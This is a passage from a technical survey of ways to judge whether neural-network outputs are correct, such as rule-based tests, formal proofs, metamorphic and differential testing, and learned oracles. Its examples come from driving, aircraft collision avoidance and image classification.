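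### When φ cannot be computed from pixels

The most useful rules for a detector depend on what is in front of the car. For an ACAS Xu network, "the intruder is straight ahead" is a condition on one input number. But nobody can write "a pedestrian is in the path" as a condition on pixel values, so a tester needs a simulator or human labels to check whether it is true.

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, starting with a written requirement and generating images that should satisfy its precondition, φ. One requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. It derives from Virginia's law against following too closely, but its φ covers fewer situations, since 10 metres is closer than the law ever allows, and its postcondition, ψ, is weaker, since it does not require braking. Any output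 that breaks the requirement should therefore also break the law.

The first of the method's three stages is to tag the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "in the same lane". For driving scenes, software derives the tags from a graph of the objects and their positions. For faces and animals, the tags come from a model that answers questions about images, and for handwritten digits, they come from a program that measures thickness, slant and height. The second stage is to fine-tune Flux, an existing text-to-image model, on the images whose tags satisfy φ. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced driving scenes with cars facing the wrong way and a shifting camera position. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generates new images from the text of φ, and a short program checks whether the network's output for each one satisfies ψ.

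Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets and generated 1,000 images per requirement, ten times over.

| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Share of outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6 | A very thick 7 gets the label 7 | At least 97% for five requirements, under 90% for one |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 6 | A person with glasses and a hat gets the label "eyeglasses" | Under 90% for four requirements |
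| SGSM (simulated driving) | 7 | At a red or yellow light, the car slows down | At least 99.7% for four requirements, under 90% for three |
| ImageNet (three classifiers) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs gets the label of some kind of bird | 93.7% to 99.5% |

The value of these verdicts depends partly on whether the images satisfy φ. Separate classifiers labelled 91.9% of the images in the first three datasets as satisfying it, but only 82.3% of those in the driving scenes. These classifiers also make mistakes, and the true figure for driving may be higher.

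The other question is whether the failures are real. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 failures for each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%, and estimated that false positives made up less than 11.5% of all tests in every case. Because that total includes tests that passed, the share of failures that were false positives can be much higher. For the requirement that a car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres, the estimate was 11.3% of tests, but all 30 inspected failures were false positives. Each showed a vehicle closer than 10 metres, so the precondition φ was not met and the network was right not to accelerate. After the team removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that failure was also a false positive.

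The estimate also leaves out failures caused by a badly written requirement. In the red-light failures that the team inspected, the light was so far down the road that the car did not need to slow down yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to lights within, say, 25 metres. The green-light requirement has a similar flaw, since a car already at the speed limit should not accelerate. Of the three driving requirements with the most failures, one produced false alarms because of its images and another probably did because of its wording.

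The method still found real errors, such as failures to detect obvious glasses on faces. It is useful for seeking weaknesses in rare situations that a tester can describe in words. Its pass rates do not give the probability of failure in use, because the images come from a generative model and their mix does not follow the operational profile.

### Rules extracted from the network

The rules so far came from people with knowledge of roads, aircraft or animals, but software can also extract rules from a trained network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that runs a network on many inputs and records the neuron values in one inner layer. The tool then trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's output from those values. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is on and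 neuron 0 is off, the output is the digit 1".

These rules have the same form as a specification, but they describe what the network does rather than what it should do. Gopinath and colleagues call them "likely specifications of the model". Suppose a detector regularly misses people who stand in the shadow of a hedge. An extracted rule might then link a pattern of neuron values that such images produce to the output "no pedestrian", and the detector would satisfy this rule every time it missed someone there. Prophecy can instead learn rules only from outputs that match the recorded labels, which excludes many of the network's mistakes but keeps those that also appear in the labels.

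Rules inferred from training data have a related weakness. In SMIRK's data, every pedestrian moves in a straight line at constant speed. A program looking for patterns would infer this as a rule with no exceptions, and an oracle based on that rule would fail a detector that correctly tracked a child turning back to the kerb.

Extracted rules are more useful for understanding a network or for noticing when it behaves unusually. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they work for these purposes by replicating a method that uses neuron values to predict whether an image has a certain feature, such as a particular digit or a shape containing a circle. The replication needed rewritten software and different data because the original code was not public and one of the original datasets belonged to Boeing.

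They kept one rule for each feature and measured its precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of images matching the rule's condition that have the feature. *Recall* is the share of images with the feature that match the condition.

| Data | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (replication) | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma tissue images (replication) | 99.37% | 46.08% |
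| TaxiNet, runway images (original study) | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny, driving images (original study) | 74.25% | 32.13% |

On MNIST, a rule was almost always right when it applied, but on average it missed about 40% of the images that had the feature. Recall ranged from 90% for the digit 1 to 29% for the group of digits with a straight line. Adding more rules per feature would cover more images.

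The high precision is probably due largely to the data. MNIST is an easy task, and before extracting the rules, Formica and colleagues removed the images that the network misclassified. For lymphoma, they kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%, which excluded the difficult ones. The driving task is closer to what a car would need to do, and its results are much worse. The rule for "pedestrian present" had a recall of 35% and a precision of 70%, meaning that three in ten of its reports of a pedestrian would be false.

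### A passed rule is not a correct output

A well-chosen rule is a *necessary condition* for correctness. Every correct output meets it, but some wrong outputs may too. In Barr and colleagues' terms, it is complete but not sound. For example, the ImageNet rule for birds accepts any of 59 labels, so a classifier that calls a robin a pelican passes.

Testers need rules that penalise opposite mistakes, because a useless system can pass rules that look demanding. A network that always advised "strong right" would obey property 3 of ACAS Xu. It would also obey property 4, which forbids "clear of conflict" when the aircraft is catching up with a slower one ahead, and property 5, which requires "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. But it would fail properties 6 and 10, which require "clear of conflict" for distant intruders. Similarly, a car that brakes constantly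 satisfies the "if" half of SMIRK's requirement, and one that never brakes satisfies the "only if" half.

Adding rules helps, but they can conflict. One rule might require full braking for a pedestrian, and another might forbid it when a lorry is close behind. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they determine the output for every input. A set of correct rules with both properties would be a complete specification, which pedestrian detection lacks.

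Rules can still help estimate how often a network fails. If a rule is a necessary condition for correct output and the test inputs follow the operational profile, the share of outputs that break the rule estimates a lower bound on the failure probability. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which this share does not provide.

### Proving a rule for all inputs

A proof covers every input that satisfies φ, whereas testing checks only some of them. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to show that the networks contained no faults. If a network broke a rule on one input in ten million, 1.5 million independent random tests would miss the fault about 86% of the time. A proof would rule out such a fault under any operational profile, so it could replace tests of that rule on inputs that satisfy φ.

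Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies φ but gives an output that breaks ψ. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds. Each unit in the networks computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With 300 units, there are up to 2^300 combinations of these two cases, too many to check one at a time. Reluplex considers both cases for a unit only when it has to, which eliminates most combinations early. It took about eight hours to prove property 3 for all 42 networks, but ran out of time before deciding property 7, which covers a much larger set of inputs.

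Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks of this type, so no method can be expected to be fast on every network. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

Provers have improved since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose benchmarks still include ACAS Xu but also cover much larger image classifiers. For images, the rules typically require that small changes to a given picture leave its label unchanged. Starting from a picture that someone has already labelled avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian, but the rules do not require that the label be right.

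Computer arithmetic also limits what a proof guarantees. Many provers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a rule, another could refute it with an input that broke the rule only if the tolerance was applied, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 contest rules, a counterexample counts as a refutation only if it breaks the original rule when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently in other environments.

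Even a correct proof shows only that the network follows the rule. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The network is right to advise a turn, but the turn comes too late to keep the aircraft well apart.

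In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the networks prevent collisions. They modelled the flight of both aircraft, with the network giving new advice every second. They worked backwards from every situation in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart to see whether any could arise from a safe starting distance. They rounded the positions, speeds and angles to keep the number of cases finite, then checked suspected failures on the original system.

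The researchers made assumptions that favoured the networks: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They still found cases in which following the original networks' advice brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other. They could prove the system safe only with tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice, and that proof covers the version with rounded inputs.

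## What can be learned by comparing outputs with each other?

Many test images have no label, and no useful rule covers them. A tester can still find errors by comparing two outputs that should match. The outputs may come from one network given two related inputs, or from two networks given the same input. A mismatch means at least one output is wrong, provided the tester was right to expect a match. A match is weaker evidence, because both may be wrong.

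### From sines to rainy roads

In 1998 Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing*, which checks a program's outputs against metamorphic relations, known relations between the outputs for different inputs. For a program that computes sines, one such relation is sin(π − x) = sin x. If a tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, the two outputs should be equal, at about 0.9438. A program that mistakes radians for degrees fails this test because it returns about 0.0215 and 0.0333, but a program that returns half the sine passes because it returns about 0.4719 both times.

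A tester can also check a pedestrian detector by comparing its outputs, without labelling any images. Suppose an image is 800 pixels wide and the detector draws a box from pixel 100 to pixel 140, counting from the left. If the tester mirrors the image, the new box should run from pixel 660 to pixel 700. The relation holds for pedestrians, who look much the same facing left or right, but not for road signs with writing on them.

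Other relations are less certain than the theorem about sines. Adding rain to a picture should not change whether it shows a pedestrian, but heavy enough rain would hide the pedestrian. Someone has to decide how much rain is too much, and the altered picture must still be a valid input for the task.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied relations of this kind to driving. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the networks that placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving challenge held by the online school Udacity. Each network receives camera images and returns a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The researchers altered real road images in nine ways: they changed the brightness or contrast, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared or rotated the picture, or added fog or rain with Photoshop filters.

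The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after the change. But a car can safely steer at slightly different angles in the same situation, so exact equality would produce many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore used a looser condition:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image and θ̂ is the human label for the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. This condition now compares an output with a label instead of with another output, so every original image needs a label. It also assumes that the label still applies after the image is altered.

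The tolerance also grows with the network's own error, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. With λ = 5, Rambo's angle can differ from the label by √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, and Epoch's by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, or almost 18 degrees. Both tolerances look generous for an angle that never exceeds 25 degrees.

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. In this table, "simple" covers every change except fog and rain, and "combined" covers mixtures of changes that a search program picked because they activated more of the network's neurons.

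| λ | Simple | Fog | Rain | Combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The total falls by more than 90% from the first row to the last, although the networks and their outputs are the same throughout.

The "simple" column includes only errors from image changes that left a network's MSE within 0.03 of its original value. Tian and colleagues set this limit because some changes, such as a large rotation, can alter the correct steering angle. The limit removes many false alarms, but it also excludes any change that the network handles badly in general. If darkening the picture ruined a network's steering on most roads, its MSE would rise above the limit and none of those errors would count.

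For λ = 5, all the researchers reviewed the reported errors and agreed that 130 of the 6,339 were false alarms, or about 2% overall and 8% for the simple changes. They describe the review as subjective and approximate, and they were judging their own tool. Of the reported errors, 4,112 (65%) came from one network, Rambo, on images with fog added in Photoshop. The total therefore shows that Rambo performs badly with this effect, but not how often any of the three networks would fail on real roads.

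The failures did point to a weakness that training could reduce. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images used the same artificial weather, so the gain may be smaller in real fog.

Other researchers combine relations to cover more situations. Chua, Tse and Chen present sequences of metamorphic relations for the perception systems of automated vehicles and report that these detect more failures. More relations can expose more kinds of inconsistency, but someone still has to justify each one and its tolerance.

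### How close is close enough?

It is hard to say exactly what counts as light rain, but easy to say exactly what counts as a small change in pixel values. Sun and colleagues use this to make their proxy for human judgement, often called a *robustness oracle*, precise. If X is the set of correctly labelled inputs and F̂(x) is the network's label for x, a new input x′ passes if X contains some x for which

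‖x − x′‖ ≤ b and F̂(x′) = F̂(x)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and b is the largest distance that counts as close.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping team, splits the definition in two. A test input is valid if it lies within b of at least one labelled input. A valid input passes if the network gives it the same label as the nearest labelled input. This is an improvement because an input far from all the labelled ones now gets no verdict instead of failing. Both versions produce a false alarm when the network mislabels the original image but labels the altered one correctly. A tester can prevent this by leaving out the originals that the network mislabels.

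The verdicts depend on how the tester measures distance. One common measure, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, L₀, is the number of pixels that change. Sun, Wu and colleagues set the limit b at 0.3 for L∞, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and at 100 pixels for L₀. Brightening every pixel of a grey 28-by-28 image by 0.2 is within the L∞ limit but exceeds the L₀ limit, because all 784 pixels change. Turning ten of its pixels from grey (0.5) to white (1) is within the L₀ limit but exceeds the L∞ limit, because each of those pixels changes by 0.5.

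In their experiments, the choice of measure even changed which of two networks failed a larger share of its tests. When the tests aimed to activate every neuron, 13.93% failed under L∞ for a network that reads handwritten digits, against 0.79% for one that classifies small colour photographs. Under L₀, the shares were 0.53% and 5.59%, respectively. Part of the difference between the measures must come from the test images, because the tool searched for new ones under each measure.

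The pixel limit b matters just as much. Suppose a network changes its answer for an image when ten pixels turn white. If b is five, the oracle gives no verdict on that image, and if b is ten, it records a failure. For a fixed set of test images, raising b can therefore only add failures.

If b is too large, some of those failures will be false alarms. With b = 0.5 under L∞, for example, a blank grey image is "close" to every other image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. The oracle would then report a failure if a digit classifier didn't give the blank image the label of the nearest digit.

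A very small b avoids this problem but leaves most inputs without a verdict. It also doesn't remove every failure. Sun, Wu and colleagues found cases in which changing a single pixel, or changing pixels by one grey level out of 255, changed the label.

Sun and colleagues call the choice of the distance limit b problem-specific. They plot the share of failures found up to each distance, which is more useful than a count at one limit because readers can apply their own. They trained ten digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate on ordinary images. In one set of tests, between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs exposed a failure, depending on the classifier. These shares are not failure probabilities, because they come from a program that was searching for failures, but robustness can help estimate such a probability.

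For a car, the larger problem is that pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. If a pedestrian takes half a step to the left, the scene looks nearly the same to a driver, but many pixels along the person's outline change sharply. The new image may then be far from the old one by either measure, in which case the robustness oracle does not apply to it.

### Asking several models

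In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to several programs or networks built for the same task and looks for disagreements. The method suits software with a precisely defined task, such as deep-learning libraries. Two libraries that run the same network on the same image should return the same numbers, apart from rounding, so a larger difference points to a bug in one of them. The comparison doesn't show whether the network's answer is right. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), between 5% and 27% of the test oracles for deep-learning libraries use differential testing.

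Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used differential testing to look for wrong answers. They took three networks for each of five tasks, including steering, classifying ImageNet photographs and detecting malicious Android apps. Their program starts from an unlabelled input x that all three networks place in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes x in small steps to increase

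Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term keeps the other networks on their original answer, and the next pushes network j away from it. The last term rewards activating a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, so that the tests are more varied. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The search stops when network j disagrees with the others.

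To keep the images realistic, the program can make only certain changes, such as lightening or darkening the whole picture or adding black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the program found 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for the steering networks and 1,969 to 1,996 for the ImageNet classifiers. One network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

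Pei and colleagues call these disagreements erroneous behaviours. The term is reasonable when at most one answer can be right, but two different steering angles may both be safe. Even when one answer must be wrong, the comparison does not show which one. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this as a main difficulty of the method.

With three or more models, a tester can use *majority voting* and treat the most common answer as correct. Pei and colleagues did this to label 100 new images of digits, which they added to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. But these images were easy to label by vote, because the search that generated them pushes only one network away from an answer on which all three had agreed, and the majority will usually repeat that answer.

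Because the search looks for disagreements, the number it finds is a poor indicator of how often the networks fail in use. A tester could instead compare two models on inputs that follow the operational profile. If each input has only one correct answer, every disagreement involves at least one error, so the two failure probabilities must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If the models disagree on 2% of inputs, at least one of them has a failure probability of 1% or more. This is only a lower bound, and an upper bound would also have to count the inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer.

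### When models share mistakes

Suppose two detectors each give a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of inputs. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%. Joint errors are 31 times as common as they would be with independence. The table gives the numbers for a million inputs.

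| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 980,100 | 983,070 |
| Exactly one wrong | 19,800 | 13,860 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 3,070 |

If the question is whether a pedestrian is present, two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer, so comparing them misses all 3,070 joint errors. When there are more possible answers, the comparison catches some joint errors. For example, if one classifier reads a 7 as a 1 and another reads it as a 2, both are wrong, but the tester will notice that they disagree. The comparison misses only the joint errors in which the answers match or differ by no more than its tolerance.

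The correlated pair also agrees more often, so it looks more reliable. A tester who sees only the disagreements cannot tell this pair from a better one. Two detectors with independent errors and an error rate of 0.7% would disagree on about 13,900 inputs in a million, almost the same as the correlated pair's 13,860 in the table. But they would share only about 49 errors, compared with the correlated pair's 3,070.

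Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of voting. With three detectors that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% if errors are independent. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.3, the majority is wrong on between 0.31% and 0.92%, depending on how often all three are wrong together. The upper figure is barely better than the 1% of a single detector.

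Software engineers faced this problem long before they tested neural networks. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides the output. Some engineers also proposed testing without an oracle by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree. Both uses require the versions to fail independently.

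Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. The oracle was a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

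Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If every version had failed independently on 1% of the tests, which is more than any of them did, eight or more would have failed together only about once in five billion tests.

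Knight and Leveson suggest that people working separately make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. The students who wrote the programs gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were most difficult. Each test produced 241 results, and a version failed if any of them was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail on the same input with different results, and comparing all their results would catch those cases. The final launch decision is either yes or no, so two versions that both got it wrong would agree, and comparing their decisions would not reveal the error.

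Comparison can still be useful despite the experiment's results, and Knight and Leveson conclude only that engineers should use N-version programming with care and allow for dependent errors. They describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. Stopping the trains was safe whichever program was wrong. An emergency braking system has no such fallback, because braking and failing to brake can both be fatal.

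*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, analysed a later project when researchers still disagreed about how strongly errors correlate in practice. The question matters again because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing extra versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

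The reasons for shared errors are also more obvious in neural networks than in separately written programs, because networks often learn from the same images with the same labels. In DeepXplore, the three steering networks are variants of one design by the chipmaker Nvidia and were trained on the same Udacity data. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find an error that every network makes, but consider such errors unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently. Their experiments cannot show whether such errors are unlikely, because the search only finds inputs on which the networks differ.

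Another of their experiments shows why the training data matter. They trained one digit classifier on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1s. They searched for images that the first classifier called 9 and the second called 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the wrong labels. It worked because only one classifier had learned from the wrong labels. If both had, they would probably have agreed on many of their mistakes.

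The table below shows how these methods differ in the case of the woman in the shadow of the hedge. Each comparison uses only the detectors' outputs, and the robustness oracle starts from the dry image.

| Behaviour | Metamorphic relation (add rain) | Robustness oracle (change a few pixels) | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses her only in rain, and the second always finds her | Fail | Pass | Fail on the rainy image |
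| The detector always misses her, and the second always finds her | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Both detectors always miss her | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A relation like DeepTest's, which uses the label of the original image, could catch the error in all three rows if the label were right, but in this example the labeller missed the person too. Detectors trained on similar labels may have learned to miss people in such places. The label, the outputs for the altered images and the second detector's output would then all indicate a clear road.

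## Can another model judge the output?

In differential testing, the second model performs the same task as the one under test. A tester can instead use a *learned oracle*, which only decides whether an output is right. It may be a trained model or a set of rules that software has inferred from data. Once built, it needs no label for a new image, so it could score every image a car records in use. But its judgments are also predictions, and some will be wrong.

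### Rules from three sources

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, present a learned oracle called ICOS. It checks each output of an image classifier against *invariants*, conditions that a correct output should not break:

- People write the input-data invariants, using what they know about where the images come from. For example, a camera that points at a garden should never produce the label "airplane".
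- A decision-tree program extracts the training-data invariants from labelled images. One of its rules for handwritten digits sets limits on ten pixels, and any image within those limits should get the label 1.
- The algorithm-dependent invariants concern the classifier itself. A random forest, which is a group of decision trees that vote, learns what the classifier's output probabilities look like when it is right.

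ICOS checks the invariants in this order, and an output passes only if it violates none of them. ICOS normally keeps only the training-data rules that cover enough training images and are right for at least 99% of those images. Using every rule raised the share of wrong outputs caught by about 26% on average, but made false alarms on digits almost 15 times as common.

Guerriero and colleagues tested ICOS on 12 classifiers, three for each of four datasets. The datasets were MNIST, ten categories of ImageNet, and CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 categories. They hid the labels of 2,000 to 20,000 images, used ICOS to pass or fail the classifiers' outputs, and checked the results against the labels. They also tested a majority vote of the three classifiers and SelfChecker, an earlier oracle that fails an output when the network's inner layers indicate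 a different answer. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of wrong outputs that the oracle failed, and the second is the share of correct outputs that it failed. Both are averages over the three classifiers.

| Dataset | ICOS | SelfChecker | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77% / 0.8% | 79% / 5.1% | 42% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 66% / 25% | 81% / 29% | 40% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet (ten categories) | 81% / 40% | 83% / 35% | 36% / 4.6% |
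| CIFAR100 | 80% / 25% | 88% / 25% | 35% / 2.7% |

The vote raises few false alarms but misses more than half of the wrong outputs, because the three classifiers share many of their mistakes.

The ICOS results for MNIST depend heavily on the handwritten rules. Without them, the rules found by software caught only 13% of the wrong outputs on MNIST, although they caught 58% to 72% on the other datasets. For the handwritten rules, the researchers assumed that users enter digits in three forms: one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, which have no straight lines; one for 1, 4 and 7; and one for 2 and 5. They assigned each image to a form by its true label, so the oracle always received the group containing the right answer. A car's pedestrian detector would have no such information, because nobody sorts the camera images into those with and without pedestrians beforehand.

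ICOS estimates a classifier's accuracy as the share of its outputs that pass. Guerriero and colleagues show the error in this estimate only in a plot, but the other numbers they report are enough to approximate it. The MNIST classifiers made an average of 790 errors in 20,000 images. At the rates in the table, ICOS would catch about 610 of these errors and raise about 150 false alarms, for a total of 760 reported errors. The estimated accuracy would be almost exactly right, but only because the 150 false alarms nearly cancel the 180 missed errors. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of about 40%, while the true accuracy was about 52%.

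A later section covers an attempt to replicate results of this kind.

### When the right answer changes

A learned oracle relies on its training data, so it is least reliable when conditions in use differ from those in training. One such difference is *label shift*, which usually means that the mix of categories changes, as in the example of cats and dogs. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) simulates a more drastic change, in which the images look the same as before but their correct labels are different.

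Such outright swaps must be rare, but changing a definition can have the same effect. If a safety team decides that a person on a scooter now counts as a pedestrian, a detector trained under the old definition becomes wrong about scooter riders, although no image has changed.

Their method, DAIC, uses a successor to ICOS to assess a network repeatedly. They ran the experiment once with SelfChecker as the oracle and once with the ICOS successor, which again had handwritten rules for the three forms. In each cycle, the oracle judged 1,000 new images of digits. If the estimated accuracy fell below 80%, or more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, DAIC requested human labels for 500 of the images and retrained the network on them. From the fourth cycle on, the researchers swapped the labels 2 and 7.

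| Cycle | True accuracy (SelfChecker run) | SelfChecker's estimate | True accuracy (ICOS successor run) | ICOS successor's estimate | Estimate from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% | not needed |
| 4 (swap) | 70.0% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 86.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 70.7% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 69.5% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 85.0% | not needed |

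SelfChecker did not detect the swap. The images still looked like familiar 2s and 7s, so the network's layers agreed with each other, and DAIC triggered no requests for human labels. The other oracle detected the swap because 2 and 7 belong to different forms. Handwritten rules only protect against mistakes that cross a boundary the rules define. In the earlier ICOS experiments, the researchers also swapped 6 and 8, which belong to the same form, and every oracle did badly.

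Human labels gave the better estimate in all three cycles that used them, with errors of at most 1.3 points. Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, likewise concludes more generally that automatic oracles can monitor a network continuously at little cost, while human labelling costs more but is more accurate.

A model can also help people choose which images to label, without giving any verdicts itself. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to list the concepts in each image. It then selects images whose concepts often accompanied failures in the training data, while also taking into account other signals such as the network's uncertainty. For the same amount of labelling, this found on average 18.3% more distinct faults than existing methods. As with other searches for failures,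 the failure rate among the selected images overstates the rate in use.

### Judging by uncertainty

Networks usually return a probability with each answer, and a low probability is a reason to doubt it. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, build on this idea in a tool called SPROUT. It calculates several measures of uncertainty for each output. For images, it uses five:

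- one minus the highest probability
- the entropy of all the probabilities
- whether one other network gives the same answer
- whether a group of other networks gives the same answer
- how well an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its inputs, can rebuild the image, since unfamiliar images tend to come out badly

A second classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to decide whether to reject the output. It learns from outputs already known to be right or wrong. For each image test, Khokhar and colleagues trained the adjudicator on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, so that users could apply it to new tasks without retraining.

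Three quantities describe the result. Let ε be the share of outputs that are wrong without SPROUT, φ the share that SPROUT rejects, and ε_w the share that are wrong but get through. Then:

share of wrong outputs caught = (ε − ε_w) / ε

correct outputs lost, as a share of all outputs = φ − (ε − ε_w)

In the best case, a simple classifier was wrong on 22.63% of the inputs in SDN20, a dataset of attacks on computer networks. SPROUT rejected all of the wrong outputs, along with correct ones that made up only 0.01% of all outputs. On photographs of food, it cut the errors of an image classifier called AlexNet from 16.69% of outputs to 3.28% by catching 80% of them. On flowers and facial expressions, it caught only a small share of the errors.

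SPROUT did less well with TabNet, another classifier, on a second set of network attacks. It rejected about as many outputs as TabNet got wrong, but many of the wrong ones still got through. When φ equals ε, the second formula reduces to ε_w, so SPROUT rejected about one correct output for every error it let through.

For images, agreement with the group of other networks had by far the most influence on the adjudicator. SPROUT is therefore likely to miss errors that the networks share. It also made classification four to five times slower, which could be a problem for a car that processes ten images a second.

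Uncertainty estimates do not reveal errors that a network makes with high confidence. For example, a detector that has learned from its labels to miss people in the shadow of hedges may report with high confidence that the road is clear.

### Scoring outputs and blocking them

Khokhar and colleagues designed SPROUT as a *runtime monitor*, which blocks suspicious outputs during use, before the rest of the system acts on them. A test oracle only scores outputs, and a detector that does one of these jobs well may do the other poorly.

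Suppose a network is wrong on one output in 1,000, and a detector catches 80% of wrong outputs but also flags 1% of correct ones. In a million outputs, it catches 800 of the 1,000 errors and flags 9,990 correct outputs. Using the detector as a monitor may be well worthwhile, since it removes 80% of the errors by rejecting about 1% of the outputs. If it is used as an oracle, however, it reports 10,790 failures, nearly 11 times the true number. The next section explains how to correct such a count.

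The system also needs a safe fallback when a monitor rejects an output. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a rejection by a pedestrian detector's monitor would probably trigger emergency braking, but note that an aircraft cannot simply stop. In SMIRK, by contrast, the car does not brake when the second model rejects an image as unlike the training data. This prevents some ghost braking, but the car may not brake for a real pedestrian in an unusual image.

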